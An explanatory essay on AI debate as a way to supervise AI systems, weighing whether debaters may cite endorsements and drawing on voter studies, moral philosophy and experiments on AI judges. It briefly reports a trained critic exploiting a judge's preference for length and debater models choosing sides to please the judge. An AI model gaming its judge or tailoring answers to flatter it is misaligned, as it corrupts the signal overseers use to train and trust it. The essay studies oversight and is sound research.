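# Appeals to endorsements in AI debate: whether to permit, restrict or annotate them

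## What an appeal to an endorsement is, and four rules for handling it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, which receives a reward in training. The method rests on the hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so that honest debaters receive more reward over many debates.

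Some questions people would want to put to such a system are value-laden, meaning that the answer depends partly on the facts and partly on what one ought to want. One example is whether a city should charge drivers for entering its centre. A debater can argue about such a question by naming who agrees with its position, for instance a political party or an association of doctors. This may help a judge who has little time to study the matter, but it may also persuade the judge for bad reasons. A debate therefore needs some rule about appeals to endorsements, even if the rule allows every such appeal.

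### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In their example, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather. The exchange follows a single line of argument, but if both debaters always pick their strongest reply, its outcome is evidence about all the arguments they didn't make.

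The proposal's central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy. They also gave a mathematical analogy in which a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm replaces the human judge. If the algorithm only checks a single proposed answer, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a classifier shown six pixels named the digit correctly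 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

Real judges make mistakes, often in a consistent direction, unlike the judge in the mathematical version of debate, who has limited ability but never errs. Irving and colleagues discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and listed five possible remedies: take a majority vote of several judges, give better judges more weight, change the instructions or setting, train the judges, or work out which questions to keep away from them. None of these restricts what a debater may cite. They also wrote that a reader could easily accept that debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, since people may not be open to being persuaded out of a mistaken moral sentiment. They left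 experiments with biased judges and moral questions to future work.

Most of the experiments since then have used questions with a known answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker language models as judges of debates between stronger ones on nine tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for an answer chosen at random. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but otherwise that comparison gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

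A debater rewarded for winning will use whatever wins, and experiments on AI debate provide direct evidence of this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured longer replies. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described the judge's outlook to models before they picked sides on 145 moral and contested questions. The models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge over the one they had favoured when asked earlier. Neither experiment involved endorsements, but a model that picks its side to please the judge could pick its endorsers in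 the same way.

### Endorsements, and how they differ from sources

An endorsement is a public statement by a person or body that it supports or opposes an answer. A debater appeals to an endorsement when it uses that statement as a reason for the judge to side with the debater. Endorsements and appeals to them are both cues, meaning any information about who holds a position rather than the reasons for it. A slogan that everyone associates with one party is also a cue, even though it names nobody.

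It matters who the endorser is. A political party takes positions on almost everything, and many judges will already like or dislike it. An interest group speaks for people with a stake in the outcome, so one can often guess its position before reading the proposal. A professional body has expertise, though usually on only one part of a value-laden question. A public figure may have expertise, a stake, or just fame. An opinion poll fits the definition awkwardly, since no single body has made a statement, but debaters would use it in the same way ("most residents want this"), so it makes sense to treat it as an endorsement by the people polled. Polls also differ from other endorsements because what residents want may be part of what makes the answer right.

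Citing a source for a checkable fact is different from appealing to an endorsement. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debaters on some tasks quoted from an article that the judge could not read, and a tool verified that each quoted passage was in the article. The judge could then reason from the passage's content. The same check can establish whether the doctors' association came out in favour, but the judge still has to decide how much that endorsement should count, and no tool can look that up.

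In practice, citing a source and appealing to an endorsement get mixed. A debater who says "The doctors' association reports 300 asthma admissions a year in the city centre" is citing a source for a number without claiming the association's support. But some judges will hear it as support, because it puts the doctors' name next to the debater's case.

Endorsements pose a further difficulty for the original game because an endorsement is usually one weak piece of evidence among several. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, which keeps debates short. They acknowledged that this gets delicate when a case combines several weak pieces of evidence, and suggested that debaters could have to state how confident they are in each. A debater citing the doctors' support would then also have to say how much weight it deserves.

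### A charge on cars

Take a fictional city whose council is considering a daily charge on private cars that enter the centre. The judge must say whether the city should adopt it. The Civic Party and the College of Doctors support the charge. The Motorists' Association and the Retailers' Federation oppose it. One debater argues for adoption, and its opening turn reads:

> The city should adopt the charge. The council's traffic study forecasts 15% fewer cars in the centre, and fewer cars mean less exhaust on streets where children walk to school. The College of Doctors supports the charge.

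Without the endorsement, the turn reads:

> The city should adopt the charge. The council's traffic study forecasts 15% fewer cars in the centre, and fewer cars mean less exhaust on streets where children walk to school.

Both versions make the same argument about exhaust and cite the traffic study, which the opponent can read and whose forecast the opponent can dispute. The longer version adds only that a body of doctors supports this side. That could be worth knowing, because the doctors may have read health research that the judge has no time for. The debater could equally have named the Civic Party, and a judge who votes for that party might then have stopped weighing the forecast.

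### Free admission and four alternatives

The 2018 debate game limits how much a debater may say but not whom it may name. The baseline is therefore free admission, under which a debater may cite any endorsement and the opponent may answer it like any other argument. The judge sees the debater's turn, including the endorsement, exactly as written.

A ban penalises debaters for citing endorsements. The debater has to drop the sentence about the College of Doctors or lose some of its reward.

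A disclosure rule allows that sentence only with a list of all relevant endorsers on both sides and notes about them. The judge would learn that the doctors and the Civic Party support the charge and that the motorists and retailers oppose it, and might also read that the Motorists' Association has opposed every road charge the city has proposed.

A relevance challenge is a separate step in which the opponent can dispute that a cited endorsement bears on the question. Here the opponent could grant that doctors know what exhaust does to lungs, but deny that this helps the judge decide whether drivers should be the ones to pay.

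Cue-free judging lets the debater include an endorsement in a turn, but someone or something removes it before the deciding judge reads the debate.

In this example, the ban and cue-free judging both aim to put the shorter turn in front of the judge, but they act on different parties. A ban deters debaters from citing the doctors by penalizing them for it. If a debater cites the doctors anyway, the judge has already read the sentence by the time the penalty is applied. Cue-free judging lets debaters write what they like and filters what the judge sees. If the filter works, a debater that names the doctors wastes those words but loses nothing else. The two rules therefore fail in different ways, and a debate could use both.

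### Three criteria

The first test of a rule is how much legitimate evidence it keeps. An endorsement's evidential weight is how far it should move a well-informed judge. This can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the endorsement if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. If the College of Doctors would have supported the charge either way, the ratio is one, and the judge loses no evidence when the sentence citing that support is removed.

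A rule should also prevent manipulation, which here means reducing excess influence, the part of a verdict's shift that goes beyond the endorsement's evidential weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges favour the charge 50% of the time after the shorter turn and 65% after the longer one, while a well-informed judge would have moved only to 55%. Five points of the shift then reflect the endorsement's evidential weight, and ten are excess influence. A rule that removes all fifteen points prevents the manipulation but also discards the evidence.

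Another consideration is enforceability, which is whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it with reasonable effort. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues used in their 2026 training runs is among the easiest restrictions to enforce, because a program counts the words and deducts a penalty in proportion to the excess. No program can count endorsements so simply. The debater could write "those who treat the city's asthmatic children know what is at stake", which names no one but still lets the judge know where the doctors stand. This is leakage, in which a forbidden or removed cue survives in another form, and it threatens both the ban and cue-free judging.

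### What experiments exist

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare these rules in AI debate, or to test any of the four against freely allowing appeals to endorsements.

The closest study is Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models write debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's turns to exploit a bias in the reader: anchoring on early information, overlooking logical fallacies, trusting professional jargon, or preferring longer text. Each of 369 people judged one debate. Together, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway human judges in a debate, but not which rule would prevent this, because none of the rewrites was designed as an appeal to an endorsement and every debate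 followed the same six-turn format. Liu and colleagues call for debate formats that take such biases into account. They suggest checklists for judges as one possibility, but did not test them.

Other experiments have varied the format of debate without varying the use of endorsements. Carro and colleagues (2026) varied the type and number of judges and how panels voted. In an earlier study (2025), they compared debaters who speak in sequence with debaters who speak at the same time, and found that speaking second in a sequence was a considerable advantage. That result matters for the relevance challenge, because any extra step gives somebody the last word. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is closer in subject, with debates about disputed claims on COVID-19 and climate. Its debaters received reference sources and cited them, but the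 study compared debate with a single AI adviser, and the judges had to mark factual claims true or false.

The case for or against each rule therefore has to rely on evidence about AI judges outside debate and about voters, courts and markets. Applying any of these results to AI debate is an inference.

A direct test would not be hard to design. One obstacle is that a value-laden question has no answer key, so nobody can score the judges' accuracy. The analysis that Liu and colleagues used gets around this. They set a variable X to +1 when side A had the rewritten turns, −1 when side B had them and 0 when neither did, and then fitted

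log-odds(judge picks A) = α + βX.

A positive β means that verdicts move towards whichever side has the manipulation, and it can be calculated without knowing who the culprit is. A researcher could run the car-charge debate in the same way. The fictional College of Doctors would support the charge in some debates, oppose it in others and stay silent in the rest. Separate groups of judges would decide the debates under free admission and under each of the four rules. The β for each group would measure how far the endorsement moved verdicts, but not how much of that movement was justified, which would require a separate estimate of how much weight the doctors' support deserves.

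## What an endorsement can tell a judge

Withholding endorsements from a judge does no harm if the judge could not have learned anything from them. What a judge can learn from an endorsement depends on the endorser's record, what the judge already knows, and which part of a value-laden question it concerns.

### The likelihood ratio, worked through

Suppose the College of Doctors gets questions like the car charge right 70% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. If the city should adopt the charge, the College supports it with probability 0.7. If the city should not, the College supports it by mistake with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio of its support is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

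odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A judge who thought the two answers equally likely starts at odds of 1 to 1 and finishes at 2.3 to 1, which is 70% confidence in the charge. A judge who started at 20% confidence should move to about 37%, and one who started at 90% should move to about 95%. A judge who ends up at 70% regardless of where they started is ignoring everything else in the debate.

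An endorser can be right 70% of the time and still give a judge no useful evidence. If a group endorses every transport proposal the council makes, and 70% of those proposals are good, the group is right 70% of the time. But it supports bad proposals as readily as good ones, so its likelihood ratio is one and the judge should ignore its endorsement. To weigh an endorsement, a judge needs to know what share of bad proposals the endorser supports, which can't be worked out from an overall success rate.

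The ratio also depends on what the judge has already read. If the doctors support the charge only because of the council's traffic study, and the judge has read the study and understands it as well as they do, their support adds nothing. It still counts for something if the doctors know things that neither debater has mentioned, or if they are better than the judge at weighing what the debaters did mention. (For the same reason, several endorsers who copy one another are worth little more than one.)

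### What the judge has to believe about the endorser

Judges almost never know an endorser's likelihood ratio, so they have to rely on rougher signs. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins wrote *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book about how people with little information can still choose well, and worked out there which signs matter. Boudreau describes their model in *The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements*. A speaker recommends one of two options to a listener, who then chooses. The listener doesn't know which option is better for her, whether the speaker knows, or whether the speaker gains from her choosing well or badly. The speaker can lie. In equilibrium, the listener follows the recommendation only if she thinks it likely enough that the speaker is knowledgeable and shares her interests, and otherwise ignores it.

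Even a speaker whose interests oppose the listener's will tell the truth if the penalty for lying is large enough or if somebody is likely enough to check. Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, add that an endorser can earn trust by doing something visible and expensive, as the Lance Armstrong Foundation, a cancer charity, did when it gave $1.5 million to a campaign for a tobacco tax.

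Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by asking people to predict coin tosses that they couldn't see. Another participant, the speaker, announced heads or tails, truthfully or not. The predictors earned money for each correct guess. When the speaker had seen the toss and also gained from correct guesses, the predictors believed the announcements and did much better than chance. They believed a speaker with opposed interests about as often if the penalty for lying or the threat of a check was large enough. They ignored announcements from a speaker who hadn't seen the toss.

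Boudreau repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, on which people differ in ability. A trustworthy speaker improved everyone's answers, and the weaker participants gained most. But when she also showed participants a poll in which other people had favoured the wrong answer, the weaker ones followed the poll and did worse. Weaker judges could be misled in the same way when one side of a debate cites a knowledgeable body and the other cites public opinion.

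Applying the model to AI debate takes an extra step, because the judge hears about the endorsement from a debater that is trying to win, not from the endorser. Even when a check confirms that the College supports the charge, the judge must decide whether the College knows much about road charges and whether it shares the judge's goals. The debater that chose to cite the College has a strong incentive to exaggerate on both points.

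### Learning from an endorser one distrusts

A judge can learn from an endorser with opposed interests, even without penalties or checks, as long as the judge knows which way the endorser leans. Boudreau summarises one reason, from a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert in which a decision-maker can pay for advice from a biased or an unbiased source. The biased source is often more useful because it can prevent a large mistake when it recommends the option it was biased against.

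Suppose, for example, that the Motorists' Association would support a good road charge 10% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Its opposition, which is its usual answer, would then be very weak evidence. The likelihood ratio would be 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which would lower an undecided judge's probability that the charge is good from 50% to 48%. Its support would have a ratio of 0.10/0.02, or 5, and would raise that probability from 50% to 83%, making it stronger evidence than the doctors' support.

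An endorser's usual answer can also be useful. If the judge wants the opposite of what the endorser wants, the endorser's support is a reason to vote no. Bernard Grofman and Barbara Norrander included this case in a 1990 model that places voters, candidates and endorsers on a line from left to right. They also found that a voter between two endorsers should follow them whenever they agree. A judge whose politics fall between those of the Civic Party and the Retailers' Federation could rely on their shared support for a charge.

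Voters treat some endorsements as warnings. In a field experiment that Boudreau describes, Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny worked with a liberal interest group that had endorsed Democratic candidates in two Pennsylvania elections, and randomly chose which voters the group would contact. Republicans who heard about the endorsement became less likely to vote for the Democrat, especially those who followed politics least. Democrats' support hardly changed, since 78% of the Democrats the group did not contact supported the candidate anyway.

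### Evidence of what?

So far "right" has meant a single property of an answer, but value-laden questions have several parts. The judge partly needs to know how the charge would affect traffic, asthma and shop takings. The doctors can be right or wrong about asthma, and somebody can eventually check. For claims about consequences, the likelihood ratio has its ordinary meaning, and a judge could in principle estimate it from an endorser's past forecasts.

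An endorsement can also help a judge work out which answer fits the judge's own values. A judge can expect to agree with the Civic Party on this question if they have agreed with it on most transport questions, and to disagree if they have usually disagreed. The party's support might therefore have a ratio of 3 for one judge and 1/3 for another without either making a mistake. Most research on voters concerns this kind of evidence, although voters also sometimes follow a party out of loyalty when its choice doesn't suit them. If the judge is an AI, somebody has to specify whose values the verdict should fit, for example those of the city's residents, before a party's support can be evidence of fit.

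The question is also partly moral. Two judges who accept the same forecasts and both want cleaner air could still disagree about whether it is fair to charge people who live far from a bus route and may have no good alternative to driving. Philosophers dispute whether anyone should settle such a question by taking someone else's word for it.

### Moral deference

Moral deference means accepting a moral claim because someone else asserts it, without seeing the reasons for it. Alison Hills argued against the practice in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She allowed that a person can know that something is wrong from being told. But in her view testimony fails to give moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why the thing is wrong and to apply that explanation to new cases. She argued that acting well means responding to the reasons that make an action right,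 so people who can think a moral question through have strong reason to do so. She had no objection to hearing other people's arguments and then making up one's own mind.

Sarah McGrath treats moral deference more as a puzzle than as something to prohibit. *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) considers people who know all the relevant ordinary facts and still take a moral conclusion on trust. This seems odd, whereas relying on a stranger for directions does not, and McGrath asks why it should seem odd if there are moral facts to be known. Her 2011 paper on moral expertise points to the difficulty of identifying the experts. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have only moral judgements, our own or other people's, for checking a moral adviser's record.

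David Enoch's main example in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) is a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and regret it later, while a friend of his has opposed them from the start. When the next war comes, the man has good reason to think that the friend is more likely to be right. If he relies on his own judgement anyway, he exposes other people to a greater risk of serious wrong for the sake of his own moral achievement, which Enoch thought indefensible. Enoch agreed that a person who defers may lack moral understanding, but denied that this makes deferring wrong.

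On Hills's view, debaters should be allowed to present a body's argument that the charge is fair, but not merely to state that the body considers it fair. McGrath's difficulty would not exclude such a statement on principle, but it leaves the judge with no good way to estimate the likelihood ratio. Enoch's view supports admitting the statement when the judge has reason to believe that the endorser's moral judgement is better than the judge's own, especially when an error would harm other people, as a wrong verdict on a road charge would.

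Part of Hills's argument is also weaker when the judge is an AI model. She is concerned with people who ought to act for the right reasons, and it isn't clear that this applies to a model whose verdict serves mainly as a training signal. In that role, only the correctness of the verdict seems to matter. The argument still applies where officials will have to explain the decision to residents, who could fairly object to hearing only that some respected body approved.

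A debater who relies on Enoch's defence of moral deference still has a lot to show. In Enoch's example, the man who defers had watched his friend's judgement over several wars. A judge has seldom followed a political party or a professional body that closely, and a medical college's record on asthma is little evidence of its sense of fairness. So even if moral deference is sometimes right, a judge will usually have less identifiable reason to trust a moral endorsement than a factual one.

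### What voters do with endorsements

The empirical evidence on whether people can use endorsements well comes from voters, not from AI debate. Lupia's 1994 study, the usual starting point, used a Los Angeles exit poll from 1988, when Californians voted on five complicated propositions to reform car insurance. The insurance industry, trial lawyers and consumer groups all campaigned hard. As Boudreau recounts, voters who knew little about the propositions but knew which ones the insurers had sponsored were able to oppose those, and their votes resembled those of well-informed voters.

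Burnett and McCubbins object to how later scholars used this result. Lupia had said that endorsements help only under certain conditions, but many who cited him wrote as if voters routinely used endorsements to make up for their ignorance. Burnett and McCubbins surveyed 1,066 people in North Carolina and 1,165 registered voters in California shortly before elections in 2012. The surveys covered ten endorsements on three ballot measures. They compared people who knew an endorser's position with similar people who didn't, separating those who liked the endorser from those who disliked it. Knowing the position made a statistically significant difference in seven of fifteen comparisons. The effects were uneven, as in the estimates for a proposed tobacco tax.

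| Endorser and position | Respondents' view of endorser | Support for the tax if they knew the position | Support if they did not | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Republican Party, against | Positive | 29.2% | 83.6% | Yes |
| California Republican Party, against | Negative | 74.8% | 61.6% | No |
| American Heart Association, for | Positive | 70.8% | 49.4% | Yes |
| Lance Armstrong Foundation, for | Positive | 77.1% | 59.8% | Yes |
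| Lance Armstrong Foundation, for | Negative | 25.7% | 58.3% | Yes |
| RJ Reynolds (tobacco company), against | Negative | 68.2% | 60.4% | No |
| Americans for Tax Reform, against | Positive | 30.0% | 49.9% | No |

The RJ Reynolds row fits poorly with the idea that voters learn from opponents. The company spent over $11 million against the tax, yet people who disliked tobacco companies and knew its position were not significantly more likely to support the tax. But these results compare people who happened to know different things, and some of the groups were small, so both the large effects and the null results are uncertain.

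Part of the problem that Burnett and McCubbins describe is that many voters don't know about endorsements. Between 20% and 66% of respondents knew any given endorser's position, and they suggest printing endorsements on the ballot so that more voters see them. This part of the problem would not arise in a debate, because a debater puts the endorsement directly in front of the judge. But ignorance can't explain the eight comparisons with no significant effect, because those looked at respondents who knew the endorser's position.

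*The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, an earlier study by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins of a 2008 Californian energy measure, raises a different doubt. It found that voters who could recall endorsements voted much like voters who could recall basic facts about the measure, the same pattern Lupia found. But Burnett and McCubbins report that voters who knew nothing about the measure also voted the same way, once the analysis accounted for their policy preferences. Similar voting by people who know endorsements and people who know facts is therefore weak evidence that the endorsements shaped how people voted.

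Experiments deal with this problem by randomly assigning what each person sees. Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014), in *Informing the Electorate?*, gave Californians different combinations of party endorsements and policy information about real ballot propositions. People moved towards their own party's position when they learned it, but often shifted away from it when the policy information gave them a strong reason to disagree. The main fear about endorsements in a debate would be that they stop people listening to reasons, and they did not do so here.

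In a later experiment, reported in *Ballot Box Representation*, Boudreau and MacKenzie surveyed 998 Californians a month before the 2016 election. They used answers to 18 policy questions to place each person on a scale from liberal to conservative, and worked out which side of each of five propositions was closer to that person's position. With only a short description of each proposition, people chose the closer side 69.7% of the time. The figure was 73.8% when they also learned the two parties' positions, 74.8% when they read about the likely consequences instead, and 73.8% when they saw a chart of where they and the proposition stood. Party endorsements therefore helped about as much as the chart, which came close to showing people the answer.

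The gain is four percentage points, and it concerns how well a choice fits the voter's existing values. The experiment did not test whether the propositions were wise or just. Party positions helped voters with a plastic bag ban and a confusing measure on hospital fees, but had no significant effect on choices about a cigarette tax or parole.

### Endorsements against slanted wording

Endorsements can also weaken the effect of loaded language. *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* reports a survey experiment that varied the wording of ballot measures. The wording changed how people said they would vote, even on contentious questions of individual rights, but it mattered much less when people also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups. Burnett and McCubbins cite survey experiments in a 2012 working paper by Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, where a single endorsement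 cut the potential effect of the wording in half. That working paper looks like an earlier version of the same research.

This counts against a ban because debaters write their own descriptions of what is at stake. One can call the car charge "a fee for using crowded streets" and the other "a tax on getting to work". A ban would leave both phrases in place but remove endorsements, which might have reduced the phrases' influence on the judge. If the effect carries over, a ban would make debaters' wording more powerful, which would undo some of the ban's protection against manipulation.

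The point is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Nothing on a ballot warns voters that its wording is slanted, but an opponent in a debate can object to a loaded phrase, so the judge may have less need of an endorsement to counteract it. Endorsements can also reduce the effect of wording without improving judgement, because people who simply vote with a group they like will pay less attention to how the question is worded.

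### When the source is part of the evidence

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), which is about how AI systems should evaluate arguments in general, makes the most direct philosophical argument against hiding sources. Loi argues that ignoring who is speaking, which many people assume fairness requires, is a policy like any other and needs its own defence. The policy suits claims that the evaluator can inspect, such as a mathematical proof, which is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. But when the evaluator has to rely on testimony they can't check, whether the speaker has relevant expertise or a motive to deceive is evidence they should take into account.

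Many arguments mix the two, so Loi proposes dividing the assessment. The evaluator judges the logic without regard to the source, considers the source only for premises that rest on testimony, and states which parts were judged each way. In the car-charge debate, a judge can see without help that fewer cars would mean less exhaust. But the claim that the charge would remove 15% of the cars rests on the word of the council's modellers, so it is reasonable to ask who they are.

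Loi's favourite case is an endorser that speaks against its apparent interest, such as a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. An environmental group could make the same argument, but the institute risks annoying its supporters by making it, so it presumably has a reason. The invented numbers for the Motorists' Association, whose support for a charge had a ratio of 5, follow the same pattern. A rule that hides the endorser's name removes all this evidence.

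Loi sets three conditions. The endorser must really have taken the position. Taking it must put the endorser at a real disadvantage, of a kind that bears on whether to believe them. And the judge must know enough about the circumstances to assess that disadvantage. Suppose the Motorists' Association supports the charge after the council agrees to exempt its members. The endorsement is genuine and looks surprising, but the Association loses nothing by it, and a debater would have good reason to leave out the exemption. Loi adds that the judge should use the endorser's own record to decide what they would normally say, since relying on a stereotype would make some ordinary endorsements look surprising.

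It is uncertain whether judges give surprising endorsements the credit they deserve. Boudreau describes a survey experiment by Monika McDermott (2006) in which people read about two invented candidates for Congress. An endorsement from the AFL-CIO, a labour federation usually associated with Democrats, made liberals more likely to support a Democrat but had no effect when it went to the Republican, perhaps because people found it confusing or hard to believe. AI judges may even count a surprising endorsement against an argument. In Loi's experiments, some models gave an argument a lower score when it came from an unexpected source.

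### Can debate replace testimony?

A defender of a ban can accept Loi's distinction and still reply that debate is meant to turn testimony into reasons a judge can inspect. If the judge is going to believe the College of Doctors, the city could have asked the College and skipped the debate. A debater who thinks the doctors are right can find out why they support the charge and present those reasons for the opponent to attack. By itself, the sentence "The College of Doctors supports the charge" contains no reasoning in which the opponent could find a flaw.

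The experiments on voters give this reply some support. In the 2016 study by Boudreau and MacKenzie, information about consequences improved people's choices as much as party endorsements did, which suggests that a judge who is given good arguments might lose little without endorsements. But the researchers told participants, truthfully, that the information came from California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, and expected them to trust it for that reason, so the experiment replaced reliance on a party with reliance on another source.

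That is likely to happen in debates too. A debater can replace the doctors' support with claims about exhaust and asthma, and then cite the studies behind those claims, but the judge can't repeat the studies and at some point has to trust whoever did the measuring. Experts also weigh far more evidence than fits into a few short turns, so a debater who must leave out their conclusion and present only a sample of their reasons may give the judge less information.

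The reply is therefore more convincing for some parts of a question than for others. The doctors have no special data on whether it is fair to charge drivers who have no bus, and a debater can state whatever reasons they have for the judge to assess. Their bare endorsement adds little to those reasons, so the judge would lose little if it were banned. But their considered view may be the best evidence the judge will get on whether exhaust at the levels found in the city centre harms children.

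## How far endorsements move judges beyond their worth

Attaching a name to a claim often changes how people and AI models judge it. This is a fault only if they give the name more or less weight than it deserves. None of the experiments below involved AI debate. Some tested people in surveys, and others tested AI models that answered questions or rated texts with no opponent to reply.

### Separating the excess from the evidence

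Bayes' rule multiplies a judge's odds by the endorsement's likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the warranted part of a shift can be subtracted from the whole:

excess influence = (log-odds after the endorsement − log-odds before it) − ln(likelihood ratio).

The College of Doctors' likelihood ratio of 2.3 has a natural logarithm of 0.85. An undecided judge who becomes 85% confident in the car charge, when only 70% is warranted, has moved by 1.73 in log odds, an excess of 0.89. A judge who ignores the College moves too little, with an excess of −0.85.

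Log-odds also allow comparison between judges with different starting probabilities. A judge who goes from 90% to 98% because of the College's endorsement moves only eight percentage points, but the excess is 0.85, almost the same as for the judge who went from 50% to 85%.

A shift alone does not prove bias, because the endorsement may warrant all of it. Counting verdicts makes this harder to see, since a small change in confidence can reverse a verdict. Suppose a hundred judges are each 49% confident in the charge and therefore vote against it. An endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence, should raise each judge's confidence to about 51%. All hundred would then vote for the charge without any of them overreacting.

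Most experiments measure only how far an endorsement moves the judge. The researchers know that the endorser's name is invented or that the endorsed answer is wrong, but the judge doesn't, and has to go by how reliable such endorsers usually are.

### Does a party label shut out arguments?

The best-known evidence that endorsements overwhelm reasons comes from four experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003). He showed liberal and conservative students a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Students who saw only the programme judged it by its content, so liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. Students who were also told which party supported it sided with their own party almost regardless of what the programme offered. This happened even when they had to think carefully about the policy.

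The last experiment tested how the label worked. A party's support changed what the students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they associated with it. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but expected parties to influence other people, especially their opponents.

A much broader survey experiment had a different result. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They told some American partisans that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position. These cues moved people's attitudes, often more than the messages did, but they found no evidence that the messages became less persuasive when the leader contradicted them. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in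 *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis with several added checks and got the same result. Their reproduction makes it unlikely that the finding came from a fragile analysis, but it didn't test new participants.

Both sets of experiments found strong party cues, but their results differ on whether an argument still moves people who have seen the cue. Suppose an undecided judge votes for the Civic Party, and the party's support for the charge is worth +1.5 in log-odds to this judge. The other debater then makes a good argument about lost trade, worth −1.0. If the two effects add up, as in the 2023 experiment, the argument lowers the judge's confidence in the charge from 82% to 62%, and a second argument of the same strength would lower it to 38% and win the debate. If the party label makes the judge disregard the argument, as Cohen's results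 suggest, the judge's confidence stays at 82% however well the opponent argues.

Additive influence would be easier to tolerate in a debate, because the other side can still overcome the advantage an endorsement gives. But if a label stops judges from considering arguments, nothing the opponent says about the charge itself will help.

The additive account is probably the better guide for most judges. Its evidence covers many more issues, and it fits Boudreau and MacKenzie's finding that Californians shifted away from their party when policy information gave them a strong reason to. Endorsements could still have a lot of excess influence under this account, since a head start decides close debates. Neither experiment measured how much of the movement was warranted. Some of it may have been, since a leader's position is evidence of which policy fits a partisan's own values.

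### Labels on bad reasoning

Excess influence is easier to identify when judges can inspect everything that matters. Whether an argument contains a logical fallacy doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reader who has the whole argument should give almost no weight to the author's identity.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models in *Label Over Logic?*. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, half of which contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or to the majority. Each participant saw either the same authorship label on every comment or no labels. On a five-point scale, comments with fallacies averaged 2.40 without a label, 3.35 when the label credited a human, and 3.37 when it credited a human with AI assistance. Labels that credited an AI, with or without human help, left the ratings close to the unlabelled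 ones.

The labels made a difference only for comments with fallacies; the other comments got similar ratings under every label. Participants in the two lenient groups also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, and Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the faster participants relied more on quick impressions. On this task, nearly all of the one-point rise seems to be more than the labels warranted.

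The same labels had little effect on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No two labels produced significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons, although the models differed a good deal in how strictly they rated. This doesn't mean that AI judges resist endorsements, because the labels gave the models no reason to think that the writer was an expert or that anyone important agreed.

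### Experts who endorse exam answers

AI models respond strongly to claims of expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They asked each question once on its own and eight times with an added line that stated, without any argument, which answer a person thought was correct. The person had one of four levels of expertise, and endorsed the right answer in four versions and a wrong answer in the other four.

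Their main example is an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on a set of medical exam questions called MedQA. Adding the reported changes to its unaided accuracy gives these figures:

| Who endorses an answer | Accuracy when the endorsed answer is right | Accuracy when the endorsed answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
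| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
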